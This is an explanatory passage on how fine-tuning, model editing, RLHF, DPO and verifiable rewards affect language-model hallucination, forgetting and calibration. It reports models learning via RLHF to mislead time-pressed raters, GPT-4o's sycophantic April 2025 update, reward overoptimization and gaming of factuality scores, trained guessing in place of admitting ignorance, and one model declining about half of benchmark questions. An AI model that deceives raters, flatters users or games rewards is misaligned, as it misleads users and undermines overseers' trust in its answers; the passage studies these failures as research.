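The blind guess explains why a model makes something up when it lacks the answer, but it less easily explains why PaLM 2-S lost answers it had always given correctly. Neural network researchers have long known of a similar effect called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task severely damages what a network learned before. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat the lost answers as a case of such forgetting and try remedies developed for it.

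In their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know. They then tested it on other facts it knew well, which they had kept out of training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the researchers trained the model on known facts alone, accuracy did not fall in this way.

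Their main remedy, self-distillation, makes the model keep to its own earlier answers while it learns. The developer trains for one pass on known facts, which teaches the question format, and keeps a frozen copy of the model at that point, the "teacher". Training then continues on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for drifting from the teacher's probabilities. In simplified form, the loss for an answer $a$ is

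$$-\log q(a) + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $p$ is the teacher's distribution over answers, $q$ is the current model's, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$.

Suppose the training set places an invented town, Bergadena, in Greece. The teacher, guessing from the name, gives Italy 60%, Spain 30% and Greece 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes Greece towards 100%. With $\lambda = 1$ the combined loss is lowest when $q$ is halfway between the label and the teacher, which gives Greece 55%, Italy 30% and Spain 15%. Greece is now the most probable answer, so the model has learned the fact, but the push away from its earlier answers is much smaller. (The experiments also sharpened both distributions before comparing them, which changes the exact figures.)

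The table gives the final accuracy on well-known facts left out of training, and the share of the unknown facts that the model learned.

| Method | Known facts still correct | Unknown facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Training on known facts only | 95.8% | none included |
| Updating only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
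| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Attention layers combine information from different words in the text. Training only these layers prevented forgetting, but mainly because the model learned almost no new facts. The paper is inconsistent about this method, since an appendix on larger models states that updating all the attention layers is not enough to prevent forgetting. LoRA and EWC, which limit changes to the weights, reduced forgetting only modestly. Self-distillation, which limits changes to the output, was the only method that taught the new facts with little damage to the old ones.

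Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the cause of the forgetting. If the model were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, any unknown fact should do about the same harm. If it were running out of capacity, the number of new facts should matter most. To test these explanations, they taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places, using either realistic names, such as Bergadena, or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all of the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 with random identifiers.

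With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for random identifiers, by 3.8 and 7.2 points for two kinds of mixed name, and by 10.3 points for realistic names. Accuracy fell more for the kinds of name that more closely resembled real cities in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning.

A simple model of memory accounts for this order. In it, each subject has a key, a list of numbers $k$ that represents the subject inside the network. Learning a fact about Bergadena changes the weights, which shifts the answer for Milan in proportion to $k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}$, the overlap between their keys. If the overlap is large, teaching the network that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece. A random identifier's key overlaps little with Milan's, so teaching the network that the identifier is in Greece hardly changes its answer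 for Milan.

These results are evidence against the idea that models lose answers because they learn a general habit of guessing, but they don't contradict Kang and colleagues' account of unfamiliar questions. Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, whereas Kang and colleagues' account is about blind guesses on questions the model could never answer. Both effects may well occur in the same training run. Gekhman and colleagues had also found that training on unknown facts harmed answers about kinds of relation that were absent from the training set. Learning where obscure places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming founders. By their formula, this harm was about a third as large as the harm to relations in the training set, which is consistent with both a guessing habit that spreads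 and interference between similar facts.

Self-distillation also worked on more typical training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, its accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 1.7 points with self-distillation. An automatic judge rated the self-distilled model's replies slightly higher.

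Some loss remained in every test. In the main experiment, it was about two points for facts the model knew well and larger for less secure knowledge. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 58% with self-distillation. Even training on well-known facts alone reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from around 16% to under 5%. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and each went through a single round of fine-tuning.

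The loss per round matters because a correction loop has many rounds. In the earlier formula for the error floor, $r/f$, this loss is part of $r$, the share of new errors that each round adds. If every round repaired half of the existing errors and broke 2% of all answers, the floor would be 4%. If it broke 15%, the floor would be 30%. Real rounds will not all do the same damage, but a method that breaks fewer answers could lower the floor considerably, though not to zero.

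### Writing a single fact into the weights

A developer may be able to correct one date without retraining the model. In model editing, a program finds the weights that produce a particular fact and changes them directly. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

Researchers first looked for where a model stores facts. They garbled the subject's name in the input so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the model's internal values piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), this pointed to the feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, which process each position in the text separately.

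ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one of these blocks as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies the method to a different kind of network, sets out the steps. The key $k_*$ is the matrix's input at the last fragment of the subject's name. The program then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer when it replaces the matrix's normal output. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key leads to the new value:

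$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,a^\top, \qquad \text{where } a^\top k_* = 1.$$

Multiplying out gives $W'k_* = v_*$, as required. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so the update has "rank one". For any other subject with key $k$, the output shifts by $(v_* - Wk_*)(a^\top k)$. ROME chooses $a$ to make this shift small for typical keys, but it can't make the shift zero for every subject. Editing one subject can therefore change others with similar keys, which is the same weakness fine-tuning has.

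A second method by Meng's group, MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once.

Researchers usually judge an edit by whether the model gives the new answer, still gives it when the question is reworded, and doesn't change its answers about similar subjects. These tests can be lenient. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. Gupta and colleagues also found that facts edited in question form failed to appear in about 70% of cases when the model completed a sentence instead. After an edit that gave Martha Neumark's year of birth as 1904, the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

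Edits can also work in only one direction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* notes, for example, that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

### What has to change with a new president

Suppose Clara Voss, the finance minister of an invented country, Norland, succeeds Peter Lind as its president in March 2026. A developer edits one fact in a model, the name of Norland's president. Several of the model's other answers must also change, while others must stay the same.

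| Question | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of Norland? | Peter Lind | Clara Voss |
| Who is the president of the Republic of Norland? | Peter Lind | Clara Voss |
| What office does Clara Voss hold? | Finance minister | President |
| Is Peter Lind in office? | Yes | No |
| Where was Norland's president born? | Lind's birthplace | Voss's birthplace |
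| Who is president of the country where Mount Serrin lies? | Peter Lind | Clara Voss |
| Who was Norland's president in 2024? | Peter Lind | Peter Lind |
| What is the capital of Norland? | Unchanged | Unchanged |

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark tests whether edits produce them, using about 20 to 27 questions per edit. Some questions use another name for the same subject, some follow from the edit by a logical rule, and some combine the new fact with a second one, like the question about the president's birthplace. Others check that unrelated facts about the subject are unchanged. The edits included recent changes in Wikidata and deliberately false statements.

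The researchers scored only edits that had succeeded on the fact itself, and only test questions for which the model had shown the necessary knowledge beforehand. Even so, average accuracy across the weight-editing methods and models ranged from 38% to 66%. Models nearly always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the subject, but they did much worse on logical consequences and combinations of facts. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, accuracy was 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on both types of combination.

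ROME also damaged other facts about the edited subject. After an edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6% of the questions whose answers should have stayed the same, like the one about Norland's capital, although it had answered them correctly before. A likely reason is that ROME identifies a fact mainly by its subject. Questions about Norland's capital and its president lead to similar keys, so replacing the value for one can change the answer to the other.

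Facts about popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. With ROME on the open model GPT-J, accuracy on the logical consequences of an edit was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Changing a fact about a well-known subject, such as a president or a country, affects more of the other facts the model has learned.

Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the model's weights. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence such as "Imagine that Clara Voss were the president of Norland" before each question. On the 7B version of Meta's first LLaMA model, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. When this method failed, the model declined to answer in 71% of the cases they examined, instead of working out the consequence. As Hu and colleagues found with their pairs of scientists, a model can have the relevant facts and still fail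 to combine them.

Larger models handled ripple effects better in these tests, and all the models tested are now old. Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared.

### Hundreds of edits to the same model

A developer who relies on editing will have to correct the same model many times. Gupta and colleagues therefore applied edits one after another to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For ROME, they used four random sets of 1,000 facts and checked the model as the edits accumulated.

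At first, nearly every ROME edit succeeded, but the model gradually became less accurate on similar facts about other subjects and lost some of its earlier edits. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the set, the model broke down. New edits began to fail, most of the earlier ones disappeared, and the model could no longer do simple language tasks such as telling a positive film review from a negative one.

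A single edit caused the breakdown. When the researchers applied it first, to an untouched model, it broke the model at once. Such a "disabling edit" changed the weights about 400 times as much as a normal one. The edited layer differed so much from its original form that the rest of the network could no longer use its output. Because the edit succeeded, a developer who checked only the corrected fact might not notice the damage.

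In a run of 2,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, the model began to break down after about 1,400, later than with ROME. Up to then, it had forgotten about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. No single edit could disable a fresh model, probably because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers. But MEMIT's edits failed more often than ROME's, and the model still became less accurate on similar facts. Fine-tuning the same layer with a limit on how far the weights could move avoided the sudden breakdown, but the model forgot earlier edits quickly and kept only a handful at a time.

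Newer methods try to shield existing knowledge from each edit. AlphaEdit, for example, restricts the added matrix $\Delta$ so that $\Delta k$ is zero for the keys it is meant to preserve. In principle, this removes the shift in answers about other subjects, which ROME only keeps small. Gupta and colleagues measured breaking points for 2022 methods on small models, so a better method may allow many more edits. But this kind of restriction protects only the facts someone chose to preserve, and it doesn't update the model's answers about what an edited fact implies.

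### Facts that change after training

A perfect edit can still become wrong later without any change to the model's weights, as it will when Voss leaves office. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on hallucination, lists outdated information among the flaws of training data collected from the web. In one of the survey's examples, a model correctly names Adam Silver as commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, but a few sentences later discusses the conduct of "Stern", his predecessor. The survey treats this as a model losing track of its own text. The mistake is also understandable for a model trained on years of articles that call David Stern the commissioner.

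New facts of this kind are hard to teach by fine-tuning. If the president changed after pretraining, the pretraining text can't have contained the new fact, so that fact is an Unknown example for the model. Models learn Unknown examples most slowly, and these examples are the most likely to damage other answers. The new fact also contradicts an old one about the same country, which the model may have read thousands of times.

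Changing facts also add to the error floor. If 200 countries each change their head of government every five years on average, about 40 answers go out of date each year. Suppose 2% of a model's answers become outdated between rounds of correction, and each round removes half of the existing errors without causing new ones. The error rate then settles into a cycle, falling to 2% after each round and rising to 4% before the next. More frequent rounds would reduce this error, but each would carry a risk of forgetting.

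Some of these corrections are better kept out of the weights. A developer can put the current office-holder's name in the text that the model receives with each question, as Cohen and colleagues did, and replace it when someone else takes office. A developer who trains the model on the fact instead can include a date. "Clara Voss became president of Norland in March 2026" will still be true when somebody else holds the office, but the model will need today's date, and information about whether anyone has succeeded her, to identify the current president.

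## Training on human preferences

Developers have to know the right answer before they can fine-tune a model on it or edit it into the model's weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only requires people to pick the better of two answers, which is usually easier than writing a good one. Developers can therefore use RLHF to correct a model's essays, advice and summaries, for which nobody could list the right answers in advance. But RLHF doesn't correct errors that the raters miss, and it can make them more common.

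### From comparisons to rewards

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. From these pairs, a reward model learned to give each answer a score $r$. It predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

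$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

and its training minimises $-\log P$ for the choices people actually made. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 means about 73%.

Only the gap between scores matters, so no particular score means "true". A contractor may rank one false answer above another, and the reward model then learns to score the preferred one higher. Contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' project agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from, and 70% of those made by other contractors.

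In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the starting model.

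Even with the penalty, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. This loss resembles the forgetting that fine-tuning on new facts can cause. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced it by mixing some pretraining text into this stage.

### How training magnifies a preference

The model that maximises this average has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

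Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model gives the composer's year of death correctly as 1874 in 20% of its answers and wrongly as 1871 in the other 80%. The table shows what the formula predicts with $\beta = 0.1$, depending on how often raters prefer the right year when they see both.

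| Raters who prefer the right year | Reward gap | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 20% | 94% |

Training turns a small majority among the raters into near-certainty in the model. The truth about the composer affects training only through what raters notice. The model improves a great deal if some raters look up the date and the others choose at random. If nobody looks it up and the wrong year tends to appear in a more polished sentence, the model almost stops giving the right year.

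In the formula, the reward multiplies existing probabilities, so rewarding 1874 has no effect if the model never gives that answer. The best available result is then an answer of "I don't know", provided that raters prefer it to a confident guess. The penalty is a smaller obstacle. A finite reward never reduces the probability of 1871 to exactly zero, but if 82% of raters preferred the right year, the formula would put the probability of that error at about one in a million. Real training stops short of this ideal solution, and a reward model only approximates what raters prefer.

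### Gains in truthfulness

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where an answer should contain only information from the input. Contractors found invented material in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. These figures pool models of three sizes. The difference also includes the effect of training on example answers, because the comparison is with the original GPT-3 rather than the model just before RLHF. Closed-domain tasks suit RLHF well because raters can check an answer against the supplied text.

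The gain was less clear on TruthfulQA, a test of general questions, some of which were chosen because GPT-3 did badly on them. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they call the improvements "small but significant" and report that the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended to give uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood with confidence.

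Raters' priorities also affected the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues instructed raters to prioritize helpfulness when comparing outputs for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A model trained on comparisons that favor helpfulness may be less truthful than it would have been if raters had followed other instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality. On multiple-choice exam questions, however, the model did equally well on average before and after RLHF, and OpenAI concluded that its exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. RLHF seems to have changed GPT-4's use of its knowledge more than the amount of knowledge it had.

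### Preferences built from fact checks

More recent work tries to make the preferences themselves depend on truth. Much of it uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dispenses with the separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ shows that, up to a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt, the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. DPO puts this expression into the preference formula and trains the language model on the pairs directly. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

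$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The developer can decide which answer counts as chosen. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds a yes-or-no factuality label to each answer and uses the labels to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is less factual. For summaries, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) replaces human choices with several automatic measures, none of which is reliable alone.

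In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and scored them with VeriScore, an automatic measure of factuality. The more factual answers tended to be shorter because they left out false statements, so DPO trained the model to give much shorter answers. The researchers therefore restricted which pairs they used and dropped any prompt without a suitable pair, which left about 3,700 pairs.

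A shorter answer can be an improvement. Cutting an answer with ten true claims and two false ones down to five true claims raises the share of true claims from 83% to 100%. But it also removes five true claims the reader might have wanted to know, and a model could keep raising its score this way without learning to tell true claims from false ones.

### What happens when training pursues the reward too far

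A reward model is most accurate on answers like those it learned from. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like those examples, and a high score becomes weaker evidence of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained language models to maximise the smaller models' scores.

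The smaller models' scores kept rising during training, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score after reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly it is lost (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the penalty). The starting model has a score of zero. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the score is $\beta d$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

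| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

Training about 2.7 times as far as the peak cancels the whole gain, and training further makes the model worse than it was before RLHF.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. The gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

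Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean will on average be only 1 point above it in quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore still improves quality, but by less than the increase in score. A fall requires errors that grow as the scores get more extreme. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are usually better, and then give its highest score to a rambling one.

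Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance, whatever its size. In the formula for reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same across reward model sizes, while $\beta$ changed. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79. The KL penalty, by contrast, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

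DPO also has the overoptimization problem, even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

The gold model was itself an imitation of human preferences, so these curves don't measure truth, and a language model that reached the highest possible gold score would still share the raters' blind spots. The experiments also used a fixed set of comparisons, but a developer can collect new ones on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model. How far training can safely go on a given number of comparisons remains an open question. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approaches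 it by treating the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets.

### Confidence after post-training

In OpenAI's plots, GPT-4 became less well calibrated during reinforcement learning, although its average exam results stayed the same. The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests how calibration can worsen without a change in accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and that raters or a checker give right answers 1 point and wrong ones 0. Over many such questions, the first answer earns 0.7 on average and the second 0.3. If the reward model learns these averages, then with a penalty strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^{4}$, or about 55. The model now gives that answer a probability of 99.2%, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time.

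Pretraining penalises such overconfidence, but the objectives of RLHF and DPO don't. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and one that also went through DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it separates the effect of DPO from that of fine-tuning on examples.

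Miscalibration makes it harder, though not necessarily impossible, for a developer to have the model abstain when its confidence is low. In the example above, an answer that started at 90% ends at more than 99.99%, so the answers stay in the same order, and a developer with enough checked questions could convert the new probabilities back into realistic ones. Users who see only the wording of an answer can't make this adjustment.

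### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Raters can also teach a model to say "I don't know" less often. Suppose it says this half the time and guesses the other half, and raters who can't check the guesses prefer them in 55% of comparisons. Training with a penalty strength of 0.1 then raises the share of guesses to 88% of answers.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They used additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data, with 15 phrasings for each, and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Models trained with fine-tuning or human feedback gave more correct answers than models that had only been pretrained, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided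 far fewer questions. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated incorrect answers as a share of incorrect and avoidant ones, the hallucination rate defined earlier, and found that it rose as the models grew larger. Avoidance didn't reliably increase on harder questions, and the models still made mistakes on easy ones, so users couldn't rely on error-free answers at any level of difficulty. When the researchers asked people to judge the models' outputs, participants often accepted incorrect answers as correct, even on questions they recognised as difficult.

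This change is only partly a loss, because much of what the raw models produced instead of answers was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than honest refusals. Some later models admitted ignorance more often than the raw ones, though not consistently. Human feedback is not the only cause of the change, since it also appeared in the fine-tuned BLOOM models, which had learned from a collection of tasks without human preferences.

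The study covered no models trained to reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples don't show how often a model fails. Models can also become more likely to decline questions. GPT-5-Mini, for example, declined about half of the questions on KGHaluBench.

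### Wrong answers that raters approve

If raters reward answers that look right, a model may learn to make wrong answers look better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and a rater had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and a rater had ten minutes to judge it and could run tests. The raters were 35 experienced readers for the passages and 10 students with Python experience for the programs. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

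The reading task used two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, since the raters mostly wrote simple tests themselves. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but the raters made more mistakes:

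| Task and reward | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Guessing at random would give an error rate of 50%, so the readers were not much better than chance to begin with.

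Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed what these numbers show. According to their article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The language model received only the beginning of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could learn to argue persuasively but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the limited information as part of a realistic design, but note that the original paper doesn't mention it.

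They then reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but again withheld most of each passage, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human raters or the task-specific reward, and they did not rerun the programming experiment, where they found that about a third of the prompts had been cut short.

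Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But they argue that Wen and colleagues' setup exaggerated the effect, and the rerun makes that argument convincing for the reading task. Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that raters under time pressure approve many wrong answers, and that training can increase the number when the reward depends little on whether answers are true.

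### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

The update combined several changes, including better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of its users. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but OpenAI noted that users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. People who ask a question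 often don't know the answer, so they can easily miss errors in an agreeable reply.

Most of OpenAI's checks before release gave good results. The automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial had gone well. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in that data.

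OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), explained that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

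This round of the correction loop added more errors than it removed, and the tests before release didn't detect the new errors. OpenAI had kept the old weights, so it could undo the damage within days, but doing so also removed the update's other changes. OpenAI also said it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

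### Better raters, experts and automatic checks

Many of these failures come from hurried or uninformed judgements, so an obvious response is to improve the judgements. Chandna and colleagues' rerun supports this, since giving the passage to both the reward model and the language model greatly improved accuracy. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the correct verdicts, and those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often with their wrong answers. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with biographies, training with the more cautious reward model likewise produced a larger share of true claims.

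Such judgements are hard to get in sufficient numbers. Wen and colleagues write that correct verdicts usually come from untimed panels of experts, which are too expensive for large-scale training. Experts would have to cover every subject on which the model makes mistakes, and they too can overlook an error or disagree. For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid the problem by rewarding answers that pass a check, but biographies and medical advice have no answer key to check against.

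Language models can help raters by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing opposite sides of a question. This might let a rater find an invented quotation in minutes. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on these aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters miss without help. An aid that catches obvious mistakes could make raters more willing to trust the errors it misses.

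Replacing the rater with an automatic fact-checker makes it practical to collect many more judgements, and the checker can consult sources that a hurried person wouldn't open. It also gives training a new target with its own weaknesses, as the shorter answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* show. Better judgements can therefore lower the minimum error rate that training can reach, but further training on the same judgements won't remove the errors they consistently miss.

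## Rewarding checked answers and admissions of ignorance

For questions with known answers, developers can replace the raters and their reward model with a verifiable reward, usually 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it doesn't. Flattery and a polished style then don't increase the reward, but a lucky guess receives the same reward as an answer the model knew.

A common algorithm for this training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

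$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

It then makes answers with a positive "advantage" $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model answers the question about the composer eight times and gives the right year, 1874, twice. The mean reward is 0.25, so the advantage is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

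This training can raise accuracy considerably. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with NaturalQuestions, a collection of factual questions. A larger language model checked each answer against the reference. On fresh questions, the share of correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, compared with 40.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the right answers. But the share of questions the model declined to answer fell from 6.0% to zero, and 43.7% of its answers after training were wrong.

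The model stopped declining to answer because of how it was rewarded. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 on average, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, might give any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model therefore favour guessing, which training has already rewarded.

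### The hallucination tax

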